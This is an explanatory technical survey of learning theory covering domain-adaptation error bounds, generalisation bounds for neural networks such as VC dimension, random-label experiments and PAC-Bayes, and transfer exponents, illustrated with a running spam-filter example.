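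An extractor that keeps only the link has a source error of 0, and its divergence is 0 because half of the e-mails in each mailbox contain a link. But it leads to an error of 50% on the new user's mail. An extractor that keeps only the sender also has 0 for both measurable terms, and it leads to no mistakes on that mail. The results differ because the new user receives kinds of e-mail that the source never has, such as those from blocked senders without a link.

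Johansson and colleagues conclude that the theory, the way researchers use it to justify algorithms, and the algorithms' performance do not fit together. An algorithm can minimise its objective and still have arbitrarily bad target error, and it can work well even when the bound is vacuous. Their own bound combines a weighted source error, a measure of how far the target's support extends beyond the source's, and a term for the information that the extractor has destroyed. The last term, like λ, cannot be observed.

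### The defence, and when alignment helps

Researchers accept the theorems but disagree about how much they matter for real data. The paper that proved them also notes that adaptation clearly works in practice, and describes the challenge as finding assumptions that a domain expert can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely, and that lead to a guarantee. The assumption that λ is small can meet these conditions when an expert can judge it without target labels, as with the product reviews.

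Transfer cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, and *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) studies which assumptions make a guarantee possible. It drops the requirement that the transformed mailboxes be identical. Instead, each kind of transformed input may be more common at the target than at the source, but only up to a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, a perfect filter is still possible when the share of spam rises from 30% to 60%. The provider has to choose the factor without knowing the new share, and the relaxation does not rule out the reversed scores in Zhao's example.

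According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), consistent adaptation requires either overlapping inputs or a labelling rule of known form, unless extra information is available. The paper examines how far information available only during training can weaken these requirements. Its example is X-ray images from different equipment. Covariate shift is plausible because a doctor would probably give the same patient the same diagnosis from either image, but the images may hardly overlap.

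Ganin and colleagues reported large gains in a favourable case, where they trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested on the same kind of digits over coloured photographic backgrounds. Adaptation raised accuracy from 52% to 77%, while training on labelled target images gave 96%. The background is unrelated to the digit, and the ten digits are equally common in both datasets, so an extractor can discard the background without raising λ. When they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, adaptation raised accuracy from 55% to 74%. The method failed in the opposite direction, from the simple handwritten digits to the more varied house numbers.

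Alignment works less well on shifts that arise outside the laboratory. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa and colleagues (2022) tested methods that use unlabelled data, including domain-adversarial training, on shifts such as images from new hospitals, and found limited success. Alignment thus seems to help when the difference between the training data and the new data is irrelevant to the label and the label proportions are similar. Confirming either condition for a new user usually takes some labels.

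### Measuring the change in the labelling rule

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ with a direct comparison of the two labelling rules, f_S and f_T. For two labels and deterministic rules, the bound is the sum of the source error, a divergence term, and the fraction of mail that the two rules label differently, measured on source or target mail, whichever gives the smaller fraction. In the earlier example where 10% of the mail is image spam that no filter can read, this bound is 10%, which equals the true error, while the HΔH bound is 30%.

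*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows why nobody can estimate this comparison when the supports differ. The source's labelling rule, f_S, is undefined for mail that the source never produces. With odd and even scores, f_S is undefined on all the target mail and f_T on all the source mail, so each average can take any value between 0 and 1.

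Chen and Xia's replacement compares the labels of neighbouring e-mails instead of identical ones. It uses *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability so that the total of amount moved times distance is as small as possible. The optimal plan pairs each source e-mail with target e-mails nearby. The average distance within the pairs measures the shift in the inputs, and the average difference between their labels measures the change in labelling. Both are well defined even if the mailboxes share no e-mail. Chen and Xia add a small entropy term to this total, which makes the plan unique.

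Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, present the theory in a revised form. Their lemmas lead to a bound of the form

target loss ≤ source loss + K₁·(input shift) + K₂·(label change),

where K₁ limits how fast the loss can change when the input moves, and K₂ how fast it can change with the true label. The bound covers regression and noisy labels as well as classification.

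For users A and B, suppose the filter outputs a probability of spam that changes by at most 10 per unit of score, and the loss is the absolute difference from the true label, so K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 1. Pairing each odd score with the even score next to it gives an input shift of 0.001. The penalty is 1 percentage point for user A, whose labels agree with the neighbours' labels, and 101 points for user B.

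The provider needs the new user's labels to find out which of these applies. Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, uses labelled data from both the source and the target, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. A provider with 1,000 of the new user's labels could also test the finished filter on them and know its target error to within 4.3 percentage points at δ = 0.05, without assuming any limit on how fast the filter's output changes. DataShifts is more useful for diagnosis, because it separates the effect of different mail from the effect of different labels.

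The separation is imperfect because the measured label change can be positive even when the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose all users agree that mail with a score above 0.5 is spam, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the source and from 0.1 to 1.1 at the target. The share of spam rises from 50% to 60%, so at least 10% of any pairing of source and target e-mails joins a legitimate e-mail to a spam e-mail, and the measured label change is at least 0.1. The entropy term has a similar effect, since it spreads each e-mail over many partners, including some with the other label. Chen and Xia keep its weight small for practical use.

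The labelling rule is not the only thing a provider may have to know in advance. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers data that switch between a calm state and a crisis, as in financial markets. If the share of crisis data rises from π in training to π′ in use, the error changes by exactly

(π′ − π)·(error in a crisis − error in calm times).

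With newsletters in place of the crisis, this is (0.60 − 0.05)·(0.20 − 0.01), or 10.5 points. The calculation requires the future share π′. Using 25 years of stock index data, Poudel found that a penalty computed with the realised share had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual gap between training and later performance. A penalty estimated from the training period alone showed no significant correlation.

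## How loose the bounds are for neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and the VC bound on their error then exceeds 1 even when the source and target distributions are the same. Sharper proofs reduce only the looseness from constants and logarithms. Most of the excess arises because the bound must hold for every classifier in the class and every distribution.

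### The VC dimension of an image network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The designer fixes the units and their connections, and training sets the weights. The hypothesis class H is therefore the set of all classifiers the network can produce by varying its weights.

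Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension d of a class of piecewise linear networks with W weights and L layers lies between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, where c and C are constants. The two limits have the same order unless the number of layers is close to the number of weights.

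The dimension can exceed the number of weights because a single weight can store many labels in its binary digits. In the lower-bound construction, the first layer picks out the weight for the input, and the later layers read one of its digits. More layers can read more digits, which gives the factor L. Networks whose units only output 0 or 1 can't do this, and their VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

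In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The VC bound needs two labels, so suppose the network has one output instead of ten and decides whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. It then has 1,730,561 weights.

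Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound with explicit constants that counts each weight once for its own layer and once for every later layer. About 70% of the weights are in the first of the four layers, so they count four times. The weighted total is 6.1 million, and multiplying it by a logarithmic factor of 18.8 gives an upper bound of about 116 million on the VC dimension d.

The capacity term d ln(2em/d) does not apply at this sample size, where its logarithm would be negative. The Sauer–Shelah estimate behind it requires a pool of at least d points, and the pool of training and ghost images has only 100,000. The cruder term d ln(2m) still applies, but it gives a bound of 163 on the gap between true and empirical error, even with the constant 1. Counting labellings gives a tighter bound. Since 100,000 images have at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings, the bound is √(2 ln 2), or 1.18, with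 the constant 1, and 3.3 with the constant 8. If d is 116 million, the constant-1 bound falls below one half only at about 2.1 billion images, and reaches 0.1 at about 97 billion.

### Fitting random labels

An upper limit on d doesn't show whether the network can produce anything close to the number of labellings that limit allows. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then training the same networks with the same settings. These labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

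| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that deliberately restrain the network. Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, even though its settings had not been adjusted for the task.

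The result limits how tight a bound can be if it treats the network as a class and covers all distributions. In one such distribution, a coin toss decides whether each photograph is labelled "animal" or "vehicle". Every classifier then has a true error of 0.5, and a network that fits the sample has an empirical error of 0, so the gap is 0.5. The VC theorem covers this distribution too, so its bound on the gap for this network and sample size cannot be below 0.5. Better constants and logarithms could therefore lower the bound from 1.18 only as far as 0.5, which is still vacuous.

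Rademacher complexity depends on the images but not on their labels, and it is close to its maximum for these networks because they can fit random labels. The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random labels. Rademacher complexity is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the first gap is small. The number of weights also does not explain why the two networks in the table have different gaps on true labels, 14 and 48 points.

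A uniform bound must hold for every classifier in H, which is a separate problem that remains when the labels are correct. Since these networks can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, H very probably contains some that memorise the 50,000 correct labels and apply a wrong rule to everything else. Training on real photographs does not produce such a network, but the bound has to allow for it.

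Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation confines training to a much smaller class of functions, by switching the usual methods on and off. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 77.8% with all of them and 59.8% with none, where guessing gives 0.1%. With two of the methods on, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. They concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

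These results are consistent with the VC theorem, which remains true but, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, requires a class of small capacity, and that condition is not met. A finite VC dimension is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a method can do well on one distribution without such a guarantee. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also distinguishes whether a class is learnable from how one algorithm behaves on one distribution.

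Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe a case where no refinement of the hypothesis class can help. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a network that fits every training label has an empirical error of 0 and a true error of at least 10%, so no bound on the gap between them can shrink to zero as the sample size m grows.

### The classifiers that training reaches

After 2016, researchers tried to bound the gap for the part of H that training reaches. Many replaced the number of weights in the bound with the size of the weights, for example their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the number of training images, m. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training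 images correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), while two of the published bounds grew like m^0.68. With ten times as many images, the test error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were almost five times larger. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more to fit. They behaved better with larger batches of images per training step.

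They then constructed a problem in which no choice of subclass helps. Each input has a short signal part and a noise part with D coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32. The linear classifier starts with all weights at 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, which sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over the sample. The numbers below are for m = 10,000 and D = 10.24 million.

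1. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D), which is 1. The classifier is wrong only if the noise outweighs the signal, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.
2. On a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which adds another 32 in the direction of the correct label. The output is about 36y, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the sample.
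3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and label. The 32 changes sign too, so the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong.
4. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original one.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples, but the gap between true and empirical error must be small for every remaining classifier on every remaining sample. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its reversed twin both remain. The classifier trained on that sample has a true error close to 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the twin, so the bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tiny test error. This holds even if H contains only classifiers that training produces, all with true error below ε.

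Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 and 1.1, a point lay on. Its test error fell like 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which gives a sample as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of these points. They conjecture that networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with small distortions around the training points that rarely matter for fresh data.

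The construction depends on the bound limiting the gap between true and empirical error in both directions. In step 3 the empirical error is far above the true error, which does not harm a user. A one-sided bound, on how far true error can exceed empirical error, would be at most ε for these classifiers, since none has a true error above ε. But that proof requires knowing beforehand that they all generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing proof methods limit the gap in both directions and are hard to make one-sided, and that their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation.

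Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence still works when applied to a stand-in classifier. In the Gaussian problem, a natural stand-in is the trained classifier with its noise weights set to 0. It belongs to a class with very few weights, for which the VC bound is small, and it disagrees with the trained classifier on 3 in 100,000 fresh inputs. The trained classifier's error is at most the stand-in's error plus the rate of disagreement. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this stand-in and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The rate of disagreement does need its own proof, which here relies on knowing that the noise is Gaussian.

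### Charging each classifier its own price

The union bound of the first section gave every classifier an equal share of the failure probability δ. It does not have to. Suppose we choose, before seeing the data, a positive weight P(h) for each classifier h so that the weights add up to at most 1, and give h the share δ·P(h). The same argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

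true error ≤ empirical error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With equal weights, this is the older bound for a finite class. With unequal weights, the class may be infinite and able to fit any labels, and a classifier with a large P(h) can still have a small bound. A convenient way to choose the weights is by code length. If a code fixed in advance can describe h in b bits, then P(h) can be about 2^(−b), which makes the ln(1/P(h)) term in the bound about b·ln 2.

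Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this bound to argue that a learner needs no hard limit on H, only a *soft* preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. One example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. In three regression problems and at every sample size, it predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly, so the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found is not peculiar to neural networks.

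With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a generalisation gap of at most 0.1 only if the network can be described in about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. For a gap of one half, the limit is about 4.5 kilobytes. The network with three hidden layers takes up 6.9 megabytes at ordinary precision, so an informative bound needs either drastic compression or a way to avoid counting every digit of the weights.

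*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, avoid counting digits of the weights that make little difference to performance. They apply to a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q around the trained values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior distribution P to Q replaces the term ln(1/P(h)) and measures how much more specific Q is than P. If many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well, Q can be wide and the divergence small.

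In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained a network with 600 hidden units and about 471,000 weights to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A randomised version of the network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1%. For a network trained on random labels the bound was above 1, as it should be, because the weights that fit such labels must be specified much more precisely.

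In 2022, Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. They had fitted the prior to some of the labelled images, so the bound is partly a test on the rest. With a prior fixed before seeing any data, the same method gave a bound of about 58%, which is below the 90% error of random guessing but far above the error of good networks. Wilson reports that later versions also give informative bounds for language models with billions of weights. These bound the average loss per word fragment instead of an error rate, and recent ones become tighter as the models grow, because larger trained models can be stored in less memory.

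These numbers show how much looseness came from treating all classifiers alike. They do not explain why training finds classifiers with a low complexity penalty, and Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to simplicity accounts in general. Classical theory has a theorem linking the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap. The newer accounts instead label some property of an individual model, such as small weights or a short description, as simplicity and assume that it helps. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that robustly connects such simplicity to generalisation, and they observe that a model with a short description in one code can have a long one in another.

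The penalty in Wilson's bound depends on the individual classifier, but the bound holds for every code fixed in advance, including one that gives short names to very intricate classifiers. It works because only a few classifiers can have short names in any code, so it still relies on the size of a set. If a trained network compresses well in an ordinary code, the bound therefore guarantees a limit on its error, but this doesn't make simple networks more likely to be right. It is an empirical finding that compressible networks can match the labels of real photographs, and Wilson supports it with evidence that both networks and real data are biased towards short descriptions.

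The evidence on where the preference for solutions that generalise well comes from is mixed. Zhang and colleagues noted that for linear models, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, picks the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data. But in their experiments on handwritten digits, a preprocessing step that halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, raised the size of that solution from 220 to 390. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until one setting fitted the data, and the result generalised about as well as a trained network. This suggests the preference comes mostly from the architecture, because settings that generalise well occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't.

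### Numerical bounds on target error

All the bounds so far in this section concern fresh data from the source. Under shift, the HΔH bound adds a divergence term and the joint error λ, and it was already vacuous for the linear classifiers on product reviews. It is worse for networks, because half the divergence is close to 1 if some pair of classifiers disagrees on nearly all target images and hardly any source images. Such a pair usually exists, since networks can usually tell images from two different collections apart.

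Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, drop the requirement to cover every classifier and bound the error of one finished network h. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* between h and another classifier h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′),

the rate at which the two disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If a single labelling rule f holds for both, the target error of h equals its source error plus Δ(h, f), since disagreeing with f is the same as making a mistake. Nobody knows f at the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source images and disagree with it on target images. They then assume that the critic h′ they find is at least as bad as the truth, that is, Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′). With m source and m′ target examples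 that played no part in training the critic, the bound is

target error ≤ empirical source error + empirical Δ(h, h′) + √( (m + 4m′)·ln(1/δ) / (2mm′) ).

The formula contains no VC dimension because both classifiers are fixed before the held-out examples are used, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With 10,000 examples on each side and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With 68 target images, the smallest number in the experiments, it is 19 points.

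The assumption replaces λ, and the bound depends almost entirely on it. Rosenfeld and Garg say that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. In the example of user B, who regards every message with an even last digit as spam, take the filter that flags nothing. If the critic is a threshold on the score, its rate of disagreement with this filter can be at most 0.2 percentage points higher on the target mail than on the source mail. The bound is then 0.2% plus the sampling term, but the true error is 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chooses real labelling rules to defeat a classifier, and that a true rule that defeats h but that no simple critic can imitate would have to be very complicated.

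Measuring discrepancy for a single classifier h does not always tighten the bound. In the newsletter example, a critic that disagrees with h on all newsletters and nothing else has a discrepancy of 0.55. If the class of critics contains this one, the bound is 57%, about the same as the HΔH bound without λ, although the true error is 12.4%. The gain is larger when no critic in the class disagrees with h that much on the target alone.

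Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images, from satellite photographs to tissue slides, with networks trained in five ways. The critic was a linear classifier that used either the network's last internal features or its *logits*, the scores it computes for each class. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true error, and the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. It separates ordinary networks from those trained by domain-adversarial methods. The allowed failure probability was 0.01.

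| Method | Distance, ordinary training | Bound held | Distance, domain-adversarial training | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 41.7% |
| Estimate from the network's confidence | 6.9 points | 25.6% | 8.1 points | 18.3% |

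The shares for ordinary training match 89 successes in 90 cases for the critic on logits, which is about the rate expected at δ = 0.01. The last row shows one of the better existing methods, which estimates the error instead of bounding it. Its estimates were closer on average, but they were too low in three cases out of four.

The rows also show where the remaining looseness lies. Removing the sampling term tightened the bound by 7 points, and restricting the critic's class from functions of the features to functions of the logits tightened it by 13. Because the method uses actual target images, the bound no longer assumes worst-case input distributions. It still assumes the worst-case labelling rule within the limits of the critic's class.

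The failures under domain-adversarial training were predictable. If a critic has discrepancy Δ, then assigning an image to the target whenever the critic and h disagree on it tells source from target with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training ensures that no such rule is more than 55% accurate, Δ is at most 10 points, so the bound can exceed the source error by at most 10 points plus the sampling term, whatever the target labels are. As with the reversed scores in the previous section, alignment lowers the measured gap without necessarily lowering the target error.

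### Discounting the overlap

Where source and target overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with h on the same kind of image. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that this conflict makes critics more pessimistic than necessary. They train a third classifier to tell source from target, and weight each target image in the critic's training by the probability that it comes from the target, so images that look like source images hardly count. The bound also assumes that, in the region of overlap, h is wrong on no larger a share of the target than of the source.

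Across 91 combinations of shift and ordinary training method, bounds from the critic on logits differed from the true error by 11.9 points on average, compared with 15.3 for Rosenfeld and Garg's method. The critic's bound held in 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.9% for theirs. It failed six times, while δ = 0.01 allows about one failure, so part of the improvement comes from bounds that are too low. For domain-adversarial networks, the bound held in 73% of cases.

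The extra assumption can fail under ordinary covariate shift. Both kinds of mail in the newsletter example occur in both mailboxes, so we can count all of it as overlap. The assumption would then limit the target error to the source error, about 2%, but the actual target error is 12.4%. In practice, the weights reduce this problem. If the training data contain equal numbers of source and target emails, a newsletter comes from the target with probability 0.92, so it keeps nearly its full weight and the critic can still disagree about it.

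Training the critic is a further problem for these methods. The disagreement rate changes in steps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly, and both methods use a smooth replacement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that with more than two classes, the best critic under this replacement need not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. To disagree with h, a critic only has to score one other class higher than h's choice. The replacement pushes the score of h's choice below the average score of the other classes, which is harder than necessary.

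With ten classes, the critic's two goals, agreeing with h at the source and disagreeing with it at the target, conflict for images that are between 56% and 100% as common at the source as at the target. Disagreeing on these images would raise the discrepancy, because they are more common at the target, but the trained critic agrees with h. The measured discrepancy is therefore too small and the bound too low. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to h's choice, and prove that it has the right optimum. Their proof assumes that the critic can be any function, but the critics in the experiments are linear.

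Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. Their new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them, and the resulting bounds failed less often. For small δ, however, the bounds from both losses still failed more often than δ allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ, but only for ordinary training. The 130 combinations include domain-adversarial networks, which may explain the difference. Marchant and colleagues also altered up to half of the target images to push the true error above the bound. Of the three losses they compared, theirs gave the highest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases with no images altered and in every case with half of them altered. They caution that the assumption behind the bound may fail on the altered data.

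## How much source data is worth at the target, 2019 to 2026

The HΔH bound adds a fixed distance to the source error, so it cannot fall below that distance however many source e-mails the provider labels. Since 2019, Steve Hanneke, Samory Kpotufe and others have studied how fast the target error falls as the source error falls. This rate determines how many source labels it takes to match a given number of target labels.

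### Thresholds on a line

*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020, first released in 2019) gives an example with thresholds. Suppose spam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 in existing users' mail (the source) and from 0 to 1 in a new user's mail (the target), and that in both, mail scoring above 1/2 is spam. A filter with its threshold at t, between 0 and 1, mislabels the mail between t and 1/2, which is a share |t − 1/2|/2 of the source mail and |t − 1/2| of the target mail. A threshold above 1 has a target error of 1/2 and a source error of at least 1/4. The target error is therefore never more than twice the source error.

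The HΔH bound is much larger. Thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on all of the target mail and half of the source mail, so half the divergence is 1/2. With 10,000 source e-mails and δ = 0.05, the 1989 bound limits the source error of a threshold that makes no mistakes on the sample to 0.42%. The factor of two then limits its target error to 0.84%, while the HΔH bound is 50.4% even though λ is 0. With more source data, the 0.84% limit would approach zero, but the HΔH bound would only fall towards 50%.

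Importance weighting also handles this case, because no weight exceeds 2. Hanneke and Kpotufe wanted a measure that still works when the weights are unbounded or do not exist.

### The transfer exponent

The *excess error* of a filter is its error minus the smallest error of any filter in H. A number ρ is a *transfer exponent* from source to target if, for some constant C, every filter in H satisfies

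target excess error ≤ C·(source excess error)^(1/ρ).

In the thresholds example, ρ = 1 and C = 2. For an example with a larger exponent, suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the correct threshold is 0, and the new user's scores are evenly spread. Existing users' scores x have density |x|, so few of their e-mails score close to the correct threshold. A filter with threshold t has a source error of t²/2 and a target error of |t|/2, so ρ = 2. A source error of 0.5% means a target error of 5%, and cutting the target error to 0.5% requires a source error of 0.005%. The importance weight is 1/(2|x|), which has an infinite second moment, so the 2010 bound for importance weighting does not apply.

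The exponent ρ depends on the direction of transfer. If the two mailboxes are swapped, ρ is 1/2 and the target error is twice the square of the source error, so a source error of 0.5% means a target error of only 0.005%. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this *super-transfer*. The source sample contains plenty of e-mails near the threshold, where a learner needs them, and the new user seldom receives such e-mails, so small errors in the threshold cause few mistakes. Source labels can also be more useful than target labels because they are cleaner, as when a laboratory supplies the training data for a noisy application. The HΔH-divergence is symmetric, so half of it is 1/4 in both directions.

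The two mailboxes don't need to overlap either. Suppose a linear filter without a cut-off weighs the counts of two words, and the new user's e-mails are all ten times as long as anyone else's. Multiplying both counts by ten never changes the filter's decision, so every filter can have the same error in both mailboxes. Then ρ = 1 and C = 1, even though the mailboxes share no e-mails and no density ratio exists.

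Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a *marginal transfer exponent*, γ, for inputs alone. It replaces each of the two excess errors with the share of mail on which a filter disagrees with the best source filter. Without label noise, γ and ρ are equal.

### The best possible rate

How fast the excess error falls on a single distribution depends on the label noise. The usual way to measure this is a number β between 0 and 1 such that, for every filter in H,

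probability of disagreeing with the best filter ≤ c·(excess error)^β.

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the best filter matches the rest, each disagreement with that filter adds 0.8 mistakes on average, so β = 1. If users label some mail almost by coin toss, a filter can disagree with the best one on all of that mail and make few extra mistakes, so β is smaller. β = 0 always works. Only e-mails on which two filters disagree contribute noise to a comparison between them. The excess error E of ERM is therefore at most of order √(E^β·d/m), apart from logarithms. Solving for E gives (d/m)^(1/(2−β)), which is d/m for β = 1 and √(d/m) for β = 0.

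With m_S source labels and m_T target labels, the best possible excess error at the target has the order of the smaller of

(d/m_S)^(1/((2−β_S)ρ)) and (d/m_T)^(1/(2−β_T)).

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that no learner can do better for every pair of distributions with the given ρ ≥ 1, β_S and β_T. Their first theorem leaves out β = 1, but their 2020 paper, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, states the rate for all noise levels.

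With d = 10, ρ = 2, no noise and 100,000 source labels, the first expression is √(10/100,000), or 1%. The second is also 1% with 1,000 target labels, so 100,000 source labels are worth 1,000 target labels. In general, if the noise is the same on both sides, m_S source labels are worth d·(m_S/d)^(1/ρ) target labels. The table uses d = 10 and leaves out constants.

| Source labels | Worth at ρ = 1 | Worth at ρ = 2 | Worth at ρ = 3 |
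|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 215 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Each source label is worth more target labels when the source labels are less noisy. With ρ = 2, β_S = 1 and β_T = 0, the 100,000 source labels still give an error of 1%, but it takes 100,000 noisy target labels to match that.

The rate is the smaller of two expressions, so a learner that knew which sample was more informative could ignore the other and lose only a constant factor. Even when the two samples are worth the same, merging them at most doubles the amount of data.

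The upper bounds still contain logarithms. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem, d/m becomes (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m. With 100,000 source labels and δ = 0.05, this raises the 1% to 3.1%, not counting a constant that depends on ρ, C and the noise. A learner that always returns a member of H cannot avoid the logarithm for every class. When the source and target distributions are identical, transfer is ordinary learning, and for some classes such a learner needs the logarithm when β = 1.

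### Learning without knowing ρ

The provider does not know ρ, and comparing two finished filters on a few target labels is too crude a way to choose between them. Suppose 52% of the new user's colleagues consider a certain message spam, and a filter trained on unlimited source data correctly marks it as spam. The provider also trains a filter on 100 target labels and uses another 100 to choose between the two filters. About one time in ten, "not spam" is the majority label in both sets, and the provider discards the correct filter.

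Hanneke and Kpotufe's learner keeps only the filters whose source error is within sampling error of the lowest, then picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the target sample. If one filter is best for both mailboxes, it very probably remains in this set. The chosen filter is then nearly as good as the best on the source, so the transfer exponent limits its target error. It also makes no more mistakes on the target sample than the best filter does, which limits its target error by the target rate. The learner therefore attains the smaller of the two rates, up to logarithms, without estimating ρ. The provider can compute the set of remaining filters before receiving any target labels, and no longer needs the source data after that.

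Conversely, the learner can minimise source error among filters that do well on the target sample. This keeps the target rate even if the best source filter is bad for the new user.

A provider can use the same idea to decide which labels to buy. For an error of 1% with d = 10, ρ = 2 and no noise, it needs about 1,000 target labels or 100,000 source labels. Source labels are therefore cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. A procedure by Hanneke and Kpotufe spends equal amounts on both and doubles the spending each round. It stops when the target labels alone guarantee the desired error, or when all the filters not ruled out by the source labels agree on nearly all of a large unlabelled target sample. Its total cost is within constant and logarithmic factors of the cheaper choice.

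### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

This stopping rule is valid only if the same filter is best for both mailboxes. In the odd-and-even example, the best source filter flags nothing. For threshold filters, ρ is 1 with C = 1 for user A, who wants all of the new mail, but no finite ρ exists for user B, who wants none of it. Unlabelled data do not distinguish the two users, so with few target labels the rule would accept the filter that flags nothing for both.

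Even when the source and target share the same best filter, ρ cannot be measured from a finite sample. In the example with ρ = 2, suppose the source density levels off at 0.001 instead of falling to 0 at the threshold. Then ρ is 1, but C is about 500. Telling the two cases apart requires source e-mails with scores within about 0.001 of the threshold, and only one or two in a million are that close. For any realistic sample size, C and ρ together describe how the errors behave over a range, and neither is very informative alone.

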